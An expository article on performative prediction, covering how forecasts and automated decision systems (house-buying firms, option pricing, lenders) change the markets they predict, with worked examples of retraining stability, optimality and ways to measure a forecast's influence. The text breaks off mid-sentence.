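# Automated decision systems that move the markets they predict

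## How a forecast can change the market it describes

A forecast about a market can change that market. For example, a company that predicts house prices and buys houses based on its predictions adds to the demand for houses. Researchers in machine learning, in which programs fit formulas to data, call this performative prediction, meaning that acting on a prediction changes the outcome or the data it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that altered the outcome. He concluded that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting work.

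A firm might value a house by averaging the last five sales of similar houses nearby and adjusting for the house itself. (Real valuation models use far more data, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) Other buyers would pay $300,000 for any house on the street, but the firm makes a mistake in the adjustment, values one at $310,000 and buys it at that price. The sale goes into the public record and raises the average of the last five sales to $302,000. If the firm bought five houses in a row at the same mistaken price, the average would be $310,000, and checking its valuations against recent sales would reveal no error, even though nobody else would pay that much.

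The firm's software is an automated decision system. It uses data about a case to produce a forecast, then turns that forecast into an action such as an offer, a loan or a price, with little or no human review of the individual case. A forecast here means an estimate of anything the firm does not yet know, such as next week's demand for hotel rooms or what a house would sell for today. The forecasts come from a model, a formula whose numerical settings (its parameters) the firm chooses to fit past cases with known outcomes (the training data). Because markets drift, firms periodically refit their models on newer records, which include their own deals. This is called retraining. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) describe the resulting circle, in which people decide with the help of the model, their decisions change the system it represents,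 and the changed system supplies the data for the next model.

A forecast can change a market when other people read it and respond. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives the example of the Zestimate, the American property website Zillow's published estimate of what each house is worth, which sets expectations and so affects sale prices. It does not measure the effect. A forecast can also change a market when its owner acts on it by buying, lending or setting a price, even if nobody else knows the forecast exists. Zillow did this too, through Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that it decided to close in 2021. A published forecast affects prices only to the extent that people believe it, but a forecast backed by money can move prices whether or not anyone believes it. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist MacKenzie (2006) similarly argues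 that a model built into algorithms and routines can have effects even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it.

The market may move towards the forecast or away from it. A self-fulfilling forecast helps to bring about what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model rates an applicant as a likely defaulter. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the repayments harder to meet, and the borrower defaults as a result. A self-negating forecast prompts behaviour that makes it false. If farmers read that grain will be expensive next autumn and plant more of it, the larger harvest brings the price down.

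A forecast's effect on a market depends largely on whether people want to do what others are doing. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) separates "trackers", who act as they expect others to act, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and their expectations tend to be self-fulfilling. Drivers who avoid the road they expect to be busy are hermits, and farmers choosing a crop are roughly hermits too.

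The sociologist Robert K. Merton also used a bank run to introduce the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), a sound bank fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit. A self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense is false at the start, and he was troubled by the aftermath, a "reign of error" in which the prophet cites the collapse as proof of having been right all along. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) turns this into two tests. A different belief would have produced a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved miss this and think the belief simply reflected the facts. The firm that bought five houses at $310,000 and then checked its model against those five sales meets both tests.

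Belief alone can sustain a loop of this kind for some time. Biggs treats Charles Ponzi's scheme in Boston after the First World War as a natural experiment, because Ponzi never made the investment that was supposed to yield 50 per cent in 45 days. He paid early investors with later investors' money, which made the scheme more credible and drew in more money. The scheme could not last, and its collapse showed that the belief sustaining it was false.

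### Whether a published forecast can still come true

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued that a forecaster can allow for the reaction to a forecast in advance. They were replying to Morgenstern, whose argument seemed to rule out correct public forecasts. They distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect on events, from a public one, which may. If a forecaster announces a price P and the resulting price is R(P), the public forecast is correct when R(P) = P. Mathematicians call such a P a fixed point.

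In an invented example, grain sells for 9 − 0.5E dollars per bushel, where E is the price farmers expect when they plant. Without a forecast, they expect last year's price of $4, and the price will be $7. If a forecaster works this out and publishes $7, farmers who believe the forecast plant more, and the price is only $5.50. A forecast of $5.50 would also be wrong, because the price would then be $6.25. A forecast of $6 would be correct, because 9 − 0.5 × 6 = 6.

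Such a number exists whenever the price stays within fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a square that has the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. A line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, as the graph of R would be, must touch the diagonal. (Herbert Simon published the same argument for election forecasts, also in 1954.) Without continuity, there may be no such number. If every farmer switches to grain the moment the forecast passes $6, so that the price is $7 after any forecast up to $6 and $5 after any higher one, no forecast comes true.

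A correct forecast may exist without the forecaster being able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know all of R, including how far people will believe the announcement. If the grain farmers move only halfway from $4 towards the published figure, the right forecast is $6.40 instead of $6. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a stricter limit. In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. The 1954 result therefore shows little more than that public forecasts need not fail.

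A firm that forecasts repeatedly can correct its errors by publishing last year's actual price as each new forecast. The forecasts are then $7, $5.50, $6.25, $5.88 and so on, and they approach $6. They converge because a one-dollar rise in the forecast leads farmers to change their output by only enough to lower the price by 50 cents. If it lowered the price by more than a dollar, each correction would overshoot by more than the one before. The mathematics of performative prediction depends largely on conditions of this sort.

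The economist Robert Lucas raised a similar objection to the models that governments used to choose policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), he argued that a statistical relation estimated from past data reflects how people behaved under past policies and may not hold under a new one. Suppose that unemployment has been lower in years of higher inflation. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms may come to expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, so that higher inflation no longer goes with lower unemployment. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, belongs with the rational-expectations school, which, as MacKenzie describes it, models people as knowing as much as the economist does, so that they anticipate much of what a government tries.

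The Lucas critique applies whenever someone uses an old relation to set a new rule, even if nobody publishes a forecast. The house-buying firm estimated how prices depend on location and floor area in a market where it was not yet a buyer. Once it bids on a large share of the houses for sale, the market is different from the one in which it made those estimates.

### Option pricing

MacKenzie distinguishes several degrees of influence a model can have on a market. In the weakest, people in the market use the model, perhaps without changing anything. In what MacKenzie calls effective performativity, their use of it changes what happens. In the strongest form, which MacKenzie calls Barnesian performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the model makes the market resemble it more closely. MacKenzie uses the term counterperformativity for the opposite effect, when using the model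 makes the market resemble it less.

The main example is the pricing of options, contracts that give their holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a set price on or before a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option on a share should cost, and the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year. MacKenzie (2003) reports in *An Equation and its Worlds* that the formula did not fit market prices especially well at first. Black and Scholes had found a rough match with a New York broker's diaries, and early prices in Chicago matched worse. By the second half of the 1970s the gaps had become too small to matter economically.

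Option prices moved towards those given by the Black-Scholes formula partly because traders used it. Fischer Black sold sheets of the formula's prices, which traders used to find options on the same share that were expensive or cheap relative to each other. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones as a hedge. This pushed the high prices down and the low prices up, towards those on the sheet, whatever the people on the other side of the trades thought of the formula. The formula also helped to bring about one of the conditions it assumed, that traders can borrow freely to buy shares. An American rule, Regulation T, prevented this, but options dealers gained an exemption that let them hedge entirely with borrowed money if they held shares in roughly the ratio the formula prescribed.

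The formula's fit deteriorated again after 19 October 1987, when futures on the S&P 500 share index fell 29 per cent in a day. Under the formula's assumption about how prices move, the probability of that fall was around 10⁻¹⁶⁰. MacKenzie cites the deterioration against the explanation that the formula was simply right and traders took a few years to learn it. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, use the crash as their main example of hedging that undermines the price behaviour the hedgers' model assumes.

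The worsening fit shows that the formula does not give the one correct price for all time. It is weaker evidence that traders' use of the formula had caused the earlier fit, since people who had merely learned a formula could also have dropped it after a crash. The price sheets are better evidence because they show the mechanism directly, though how much they explain is open to dispute. Mixon (2009) credits the new exchanges with the rapid growth in option trading and gives the formula a secondary role, because some aspects of option pricing did not change when trading grew and the formula refined methods that traders were already pursuing.

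Not just any formula could have done the same. Donald MacKenzie argues that if Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices twice as high, traders who relied on them would have steadily lost money and stopped using them. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), by MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, credits the formula's success partly to its use in trading, and they also hold that performativity has limits. The house-buying firm faces a similar constraint, because it eventually has to sell to people who do not use its valuations.

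### Errors that look alike from inside the firm

A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that a model changed a market, as MacKenzie concedes, because prices may have moved for other reasons. Firms face the same problem when their forecasts are wrong. Suppose the house-buying firm resells its houses for an average of $10,000 less than it valued them. At least four things could have caused the gap.

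The system itself was one influence on the prices it predicted. The firm's buying raised prices on the street, and the higher prices fed into its next valuations. When the firm stopped buying and began to sell, prices fell back.

The selection effect is the error that arises because the other side accepts mainly the offers that are mistaken in its favour. It can occur even when prices do not move. Suppose the firm values ten houses, each worth $300,000, and puts five of them $10,000 too high and five $10,000 too low, so that its average error is zero. Owners who have a fair idea of what their houses are worth refuse the low offers and accept the high ones. The firm therefore buys five houses and overpays by $10,000 for each.

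Strategic response means that people change their behaviour or their data because they know how the system decides. An owner who hears that extra bedrooms raise the model's offer a lot might put up a partition wall to create one. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic give the example of government poverty scores, where people adapt once the score is used to decide who gets benefits, and the statistical patterns behind it no longer hold.

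Or the cause may be an outside change, one that would have happened even without the system. For example, mortgage rates might rise and lower the value of every house in the city by $10,000.

All of these causes look the same in the firm's accounts, as a resale price below the valuation, but they need different fixes. Retraining on recent sales will correct for higher mortgage rates, after a delay. It does little about the selection effect, because the retrained model will still value some houses too high and others too low, and owners will still choose which offers to accept. If the firm's own purchases have raised recent sale prices, retraining builds that distortion into the next offers. The causes also combine. Owners' choices may leave the firm with five houses bought at $310,000, and those five sales then influence its next valuation.

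Selective observation makes these effects harder to sort out, because a firm often sees outcomes only for the cases that its own decisions let through. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a lender's later training data may hold only the loans it approved, so if its model wrongly rejects people with irregular incomes, the lender will have no repayment records that reveal the mistake. A firm that buys houses has somewhat better information, since a house it failed to win often sells to someone else at a price the firm can look up. To get comparable information, a lender would have to make some loans that its model advises against and accept the losses on those that aren't repaid.

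## The mathematics of predictions that change their own data

Machine learning usually assumes that the data would look the same without the model. In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field of the same name, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) dropped this assumption and let the data depend on which model is in use. Grunberg and Modigliani had asked whether a single published number could come true. Perdomo and colleagues extended this question to models that make a separate forecast for every house or borrower. They also asked whether a firm will ever arrive at a model whose forecasts come true just by retraining repeatedly.

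### The definitions

Let θ stand for the model's parameters. In a simple house-price model, these might be the value of a square metre and the value of an extra bedroom. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of the data that the world produces once the model with parameters θ is in use. The data include the inputs to a forecast, such as floor area, and the outcome, such as the sale price, and the model may change either. The firm does not know the map, and can learn D(θ) for a particular θ only by using that model and looking at the cases that follow.

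A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), scores how wrong the model is about a single case z. A common choice is the squared error, (price − forecast)². The average loss over a body of data D is the risk, Risk(θ, D). Ordinary learning holds D fixed and looks for the θ with the lowest risk. The performative risk is a model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Because θ appears twice, changing it alters both the forecasts and the cases they have to match. This leaves two ways for a model to be the best one. A performatively stable model, θₛ, has the lowest risk on the data it produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged:

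Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ

A performatively optimal model, θₒ, has the lowest performative risk of all available models:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

Testing whether θₛ is stable means scoring every alternative on the data that θₛ produced, while testing whether it is optimal means scoring each alternative on the data that alternative would have produced. A firm can check stability with records it already has, but it has no records of what the market would have done under models it never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no reason to change them even if a better model exists.

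The last definition limits how strongly the world reacts. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. On the left, W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the cases in one dataset must move to turn it into the other. If every sale price rises by $1,000 and nothing else changes, W is $1,000. If ε is zero, the model has no effect on the data, and stability and optimality both reduce to ordinary learning.

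### A coin that reacts to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models. A model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ for one kind of coin and 0.5 − θ for another. The true probabilities are 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, so changing the forecast moves the true probability in the same direction. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the first kind lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the true figure by two points. A product that sells a little better when the shop expects it to sell, and so displays it prominently, would behave in much the same way.

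Fitting the model to data from before it had any influence gives θ = 0.2, which forecasts a 70 per cent chance of heads for the first kind of coin. Once that model is in use, the coin lands heads 74 per cent of the time. Repeated retraining gives θ = 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast and the true figure are both 75 per cent.

The performative risk is PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². It is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333, so the stable model does not have the smallest error.

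| Model | θ | Forecast of heads, first kind | True frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the smallest error even though it overstates the first coin's chance of heads by almost seven percentage points. Part of the squared error comes from the gap between the forecast and the true probability. The rest comes from the coin's randomness, which is greatest when the coin is fair and shrinks as the odds become more lopsided. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one adds 0.0044 to the error from the gap but cuts the error from randomness by 0.0086, because the more extreme forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

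A forecaster can predict better by fitting the current data, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "learning", or by moving the data somewhere easier to predict, which they call "steering". How far a firm can steer depends on its performative power, which is how much it can change people's behaviour or outcomes by changing its algorithm. Performative power does not measure whether the firm has an incentive to steer. Retraining on the latest data never accounts for the benefit of steering, because each round treats those data as fixed.

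### When retraining settles down

The main theorem concerns an idealised form of retraining. The firm uses a model, observes all the data that result, adopts whichever model fits those data best, and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if the loss is strongly convex with constant γ, smooth with constant β, and

ε < γ/β

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

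To see what strong convexity means, picture the loss as a curve over the possible values of a parameter. The loss is strongly convex if the curve bends upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. A large γ means that error rises quickly as the parameter moves away from its best value. Smoothness limits how much the slope of the curve can change when the data change, and β is the most it can change when a data point moves by one unit. (The original statement also limits how fast the slope changes with the parameters.)

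The proof compares two firms in identical but separate markets, using models a distance d apart. By the definition of sensitivity, their data differ by at most εd. By smoothness, the slopes of their risk curves then differ by at most βεd at any given point. The second firm's retrained model lies at the bottom of its own curve, where the slope is zero, so the first firm's curve has a slope of at most βεd at that point. On a strongly convex curve, the slope is at least γ times the distance to the bottom. The two retrained models are therefore at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below one, retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged and that repeated retraining approaches it.

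Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weakly the world reacts. In one example, the loss is proportional to yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. If θ is positive, then y is positive, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Moving to −1 makes y negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 for ever, even if ε is a millionth, although θ = 0 would be stable.

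### Feedback gain in a housing market

A housing market with only one number to forecast makes the theorem easier to see. Suppose houses in a district would sell for v = $300,000 if nobody forecast their price, and that a firm's forecast moves the price as follows:

price = v + k × (forecast − v)

Here k is the feedback gain, the share of a forecast error that reappears in the next market price. The firm starts with a forecast of $330,000 and then uses each price as its next forecast.

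| Feedback gain | 1st forecast | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | $330,000 | $315,000 | $307,500 | $303,750 | $301,875 |
| k = 1 | $330,000 | $330,000 | $330,000 | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| k = 1.2 | $330,000 | $336,000 | $343,200 | $351,840 | $362,208 |
| k = −0.5 | $330,000 | $285,000 | $307,500 | $296,250 | $301,875 |

Each round multiplies the error by the gain, k. With a gain of 0.5, the error halves every round. With a gain of 1, the error never shrinks, because every forecast comes true and the firm sees nothing to correct. With a gain of 1.2, the firm keeps finding that its forecast was too low and raises it, which raises the price further. With a gain of −0.5, as in the grain market, the forecasts alternate between above and below $300,000 and get closer to it each round.

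The loss (price − forecast)² has a curvature of 2, and its slope changes by 2 for every dollar the price moves, so γ and β are both 2. Changing the forecast by a dollar moves the price by |k| dollars, so ε = |k|. The theorem's condition, ε < γ/β, therefore becomes |k| < 1.

A firm whose gain is just inside the threshold may still wait a long time for its forecast to correct itself. At a gain of 0.5, the forecast comes within $1,000 of v after 5 rounds of retraining. At 0.9 this takes 33 rounds, and at 0.99 it takes 339. The error is also hard to notice, because the gap between the forecast and the next price is only (1 − k) times the true error. With a gain of 0.9, a valuation that is $30,000 too high misses the next sale price by $3,000.

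The word "stable" can mislead too. With a gain of 1.2, a forecast of exactly $300,000 is performatively stable, since it would come true and retraining would not change it. But if the forecast is off by even a dollar, retraining moves it further away.

### Responses that jump

Some markets have no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least a half and 1 if it is lower. For instance, θ could be the forecast probability of a traffic jam on a bridge. Every driver avoids the bridge if the forecast is 50 per cent or more, so there is no jam, and takes it if the forecast is lower, which causes one. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0, with the largest possible error every time. The performatively optimal forecast is a half, which has a squared error of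 0.25 instead of 1. It isn't stable, because drivers avoid the bridge and retraining then changes the forecast to 0.

No finite sensitivity covers this response, because a tiny change in the forecast flips the outcome. Such jumps are common when people act on a cut-off, such as lenders who approve everyone above a given score. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of public schools in Wisconsin that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. The actual graduation rate jumps at that threshold.

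Farina and Perdomo solve this by letting the firm choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that many standard learning methods lead to a stable mixture however the world responds, as long as the firm draws at random from all the models it has produced. One of these methods is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. In the bridge example, this gives forecasts of 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2.

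In the housing market, retraining on all past prices corrects overshooting but not self-fulfilling errors. With a gain of −2, using the last price gives forecasts of $330,000, $240,000, $420,000 and $60,000. Using the average of all past prices gives $330,000, $240,000, $330,000 and then $300,000, where the forecast stays. With a gain of 1.2, averaging only slows the climb, and the forecasts still rise to $336,000, $339,600 and $342,240. If the firm caps its forecasts at $400,000, they eventually reach the cap and stay there. That outcome is stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense, because the market price is then $420,000 and no permitted forecast is closer to it. The $400,000 forecast is also $100,000 above what the houses would sell for without the firm.

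Randomising also avoids a computational problem. When the loss is convex, the parameters have fixed bounds and the response has no jumps, a stable model always exists even without randomising, but it may be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ is even slightly above one, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Researchers think a fast method is unlikely to exist. The result concerns the worst case in models with many parameters. In the one-number housing market, trying a few forecasts would soon reveal the stable one, $300,000, even with a gain of 1.2.

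Trying out models is often harder than collecting data. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo describe a large social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their procedure needs far fewer trials than their earlier one, roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision, so making the result ten times as precise adds a fixed number of trials. If εβ/γ is at most one, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. They call the older theory's requirement that models have only a weak and smoothly varying influence "patently false in practice".

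### Memory, rivals and outside change

The original framework makes three further assumptions that do not hold in real markets. The first is that the data depend only on the model now in use, not on earlier ones. The second is that there is only one firm. The third is that the distribution map never changes, so using the same model in two different years must produce the same data.

Markets have memory, because people take time to react and past prices influence new ones. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that traffic may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to work out how a lender's model treats them. "Stateful" versions of the theory, which Gavin Brown and colleagues introduced, replace the distribution map with a rule that computes the next data from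 the current model and the current data. Retraining still converges if the next data depend weakly enough on both.

Memory slows the housing market. Suppose the gain is 0.5, but only a fifth of the market reacts in each round while the rest repeats the last price. If the last price and the forecast both start at $330,000, the error shrinks by 10 per cent a round instead of by half, and the forecast takes 33 rounds to come within $1,000 of v. A market with no memory and a gain of 0.9 would produce exactly the same forecasts and prices, so a firm looking only at this history could not tell a slow market from one that its forecasts strongly influence.

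When several firms forecast the same price, their effects add up. If one firm's forecast has a gain of 0.3, its errors die out quickly. If three such firms all base their next forecasts on the last price, the combined gain is 0.9. A fourth firm raises it to 1.2, and the errors grow with each forecast. Each firm could test its own influence, correctly find that it is small, and still be part of an unstable market.

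Kehrenberg and colleagues review multi-player versions of the problem, in which the data depend on every firm's model. Adhyyan Narang and colleagues proved that when all the firms retrain at once, their models converge under conditions like those of the original theorem. Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu analysed when such systems converge and when they become chaotic. Farina and Perdomo's result about mixtures extends to several firms and to markets with memory, but it guarantees only that no firm would have done better on the data it saw by using a single fixed model.

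Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, relax the assumption that the world changes only in response to the model. In their framework, the data in round t are a blend:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) × D(θ) + αₜ × Pₜ

Pₜ is the part of the data that the model does not affect, and αₜ is its share of the total. Pₜ may differ from one round to the next, so the stable model can move too, and the aim is to stay close to it. When α is constant, the condition for retraining to keep up with it is ε < γ/((1 − α)β), which is easier to meet than the original condition because part of the data does not react to the model.

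Outside influences can therefore steady a market, but a change in them can move the stable forecast by much more than the change itself. Suppose that the gain is 1.2 but a quarter of sales ignore the forecast and average $300,000. The overall gain is then 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, and forecasts that would have diverged now converge. But if higher mortgage rates lower the average price of those independent sales by $30,000, the stable forecast falls by $75,000, because their lower prices reduce the forecast, which lowers the prices of the other sales, which reduces the forecast again. Lee and Zrnic's general formula for how far the stable model can move in one round accounts for this amplification, which grows as the overall gain approaches 1.

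One simulation of retraining used the credit records of 30,000 people, some of whom altered their data to improve their scores. The measure was the total, over time, of how much worse the retrained model did than each round's stable model. When the independent part of the data varied randomly, retraining did better if that part's share shrank quickly. When the independent part stayed fixed, retraining did better if its share was larger, and best when the model had no effect on the data. Real firms would have to estimate α, and the simulation does not show how well they could.

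### Using the theory on real systems

Nobody seems to have measured a full distribution map, and Kehrenberg and colleagues write in their survey that they know of no real-world dataset that records one. A firm would learn D(θ) only for the models it tried, and trying many of them on real customers could be very expensive or unethical. Most experiments instead take an existing dataset, such as credit records, and add an assumed reaction to the model. These experiments can show whether an algorithm works under that assumption, but not whether borrowers react that way. Kehrenberg and colleagues also warn that repeated retraining may need many rounds with many new cases in each, which is practical mainly when a simulation can easily generate the cases.

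The theorem's conditions may be too strict in one respect, because methods sometimes work where no proof covers them. *Performative Prediction made practical*, a 2026 study on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested several methods in a simulated shop with 100 products whose demand fell as their prices rose. The loss, minus the revenue, was not strongly convex. In a one-product version, full retraining did not converge, but retraining in small steps converged to the stable prices, as it did with 100 products. A method that accounted for how demand responds to price reached the optimal prices.

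A performatively stable price can be far from the optimal one. Suppose a shop sells 100 units at $10 and loses 10 sales for every dollar it adds to the price. While the shop still has sales, a model that takes current demand as fixed will predict more revenue from a higher price. Retraining in small steps therefore raises the price until it reaches $20, where nobody buys anything. That price is performatively stable because, with no demand, the model predicts zero revenue at every price. The optimal price is $10, which brings in $1,000. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the response is weak and the loss is strongly convex, but neither a firm nor a regulator can assume this for a system that sets prices.

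The study also trained a small neural network, whose loss is generally not convex, on credit data with simulated gaming by applicants. To judge whether training had settled, it tracked two slopes of the risk. The first is how the risk changes with the model while the data stay fixed, and the second is how it changes because the data respond. The first slope is zero at a stable model, and the two sum to zero at an optimal model. Small-step retraining reached a stable model by this test. The methods that allowed for the applicants' response reached a point where both slopes were close to zero, though a better model could exist elsewhere.

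Measuring the second slope requires knowing how the data respond. The simulation supplied that information, but a real firm would usually lack it. The study calls performative prediction "in many ways, a cursed field" for this reason, and says practitioners often prefer plain retraining because it needs no model of the response. One of its proposals is to focus on cases where a forecast changes the outcome but not the facts used to make the forecast, since firms often already have records of their forecasts and what followed.

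House valuation partly fits this description, because a forecast may change a sale price but not the floor area. But the theory for such cases also assumes that each outcome depends only on its own forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for drivers, whose journey times depend on where the navigation system sends everyone else. It also fails for houses if one overpriced purchase leads neighbours to ask for more. A study that compared each house's valuation only with its own sale price would miss this effect on neighbouring prices.

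## How the effect is measured, and what Zillow's house-price estimates show

House-price forecasts would correlate with sale prices even if nobody saw the forecasts. A good valuation model gives a higher figure to a house with a large garden because buyers pay more for large gardens. The same correlation would appear if buyers paid whatever figure they read on a website. To distinguish between these two explanations, a researcher needs forecasts that differ for reasons unrelated to what the houses are worth.

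The most direct way to measure the effect is to change the forecasts at random. A property website could toss a coin for each house and add 2 per cent to its published estimate if the coin lands heads. The houses with raised estimates would otherwise be like the rest on average, so if they sold for 1 per cent more, the higher estimates must have caused it. This method fails if a high price for one house raises the price of the house next door, because the experiment then also affects houses whose estimates it didn't change. The website could toss a coin for each town instead, but it would need a lot of towns.

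Outside researchers can rarely run such an experiment, but they can look for a sudden update to the algorithm. Suppose an update on 1 April raises the estimate of every house with a garage by 4 per cent, while buyers' demand for garages stays the same. If owners of these houses immediately ask 3 per cent more, compared with owners of houses without garages, then each extra 1 per cent on the estimate adds about 0.75 per cent to the asking price. Economists call the update an instrument, meaning something that changes the forecast and can affect the price only through the forecast. Researchers have to assume that the update has no other link to the price, which would be false if the firm had made it because demand for garages had just jumped.

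Researchers can also use staggered adoption. If a system arrives in some cities a year before others, they can compare how prices changed over that year in the two groups. The comparison shows the effect of having the system at all, provided that prices in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. That assumption is doubtful if the firm started with the cities where prices were about to rise.

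### What a firm can learn from its own records

A firm that has kept a record of its past forecasts may be able to measure their influence without an experiment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when this is possible. The quantity they want is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome Y for cases with features x if the firm issued the forecast ŷ, regardless of what its model would have forecast. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to a forecast that happened to be ŷ.

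Records of features, forecasts and outcomes are usually not enough to measure how forecasts affect outcomes, because most models always give the same forecast for the same features. If every three-bedroom house of 100 square metres gets a forecast of $300,000 and sells for about $306,000, the records don't show what such a house would have sold for with a forecast of $290,000. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a firm cannot recover the effect of such forecasts from its records, however many cases it has.

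Some systems already supply the missing variation. A firm may add random noise to its forecasts, for instance to protect privacy, so that identical houses get different figures. Forecasts may also jump at certain thresholds. Suppose a model's forecast rises by $10,000 at 150 square metres, although buyers see nothing special about that size. If sale prices jump by $4,000 at the same point, 40 per cent of the jump in the forecast has carried over into prices. A model can also be more complicated than the market it describes. If value rises in a straight line with floor area but the forecasts follow a curve, any trace of that curve in sale prices must have come from the forecasts. The last two methods assume that the effects of the house's features and of the forecast add together.

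Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on American census data about income, with a simulated reaction to forecasts added. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from both the features and the first model's forecasts, then checked how well it predicted outcomes when a quite different model replaced the first. If the first model's forecasts had noise, steps or extra complexity, the second model did as well as one trained on data from the replacement, and even a little noise was enough. With none of these, including the forecasts made the predictions worse than leaving them out, because the second model attributed the features' entire effect to the forecasts.

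The method assumes that each forecast affects only its own case, which is doubtful for neighbouring houses. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise firms to use it for small changes to a model and to move gradually. They also say firms should log their forecasts, which few datasets contain. Randomising is often impossible. A lender, for example, would have to assign interest rates by lottery, which they say regulation currently rules out.

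### Performative power

A regulator may want to know how far a firm could move people if it chose to, as well as what its present forecasts do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is a group of people and F is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm. For each person u, z(u) is their present data or behaviour, z_f(u) is what it would be after the change f, and dist is the distance between the two. The sum runs over everyone in U. So the formula takes each possible change, averages how far it would move people, and picks the change that would move them most. (Strictly, P is a supremum, since there may be no single largest value.)

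Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any one change gives a lower bound on P. Suppose each 1 per cent increase in a website's estimates raises asking prices by 0.7 per cent, and F contains every change of up to 5 per cent. If one house's estimate does not affect another's price, the website's power over asking prices is at least 3.5 per cent. The result depends heavily on the choice of F, U and dist, but the measure does not require deciding where the market begins and ends or what a competitive price would be, both of which are hard to establish for online platforms. Hardt and colleagues also stress that power is not the same as harm, which needs a separate argument.

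The definition puts a number on the difference between learning from a population and steering it. Let R(φ, θ) be the average error of a model θ on data that the firm's existing model φ produces. The performative risk of θ then splits into two parts:

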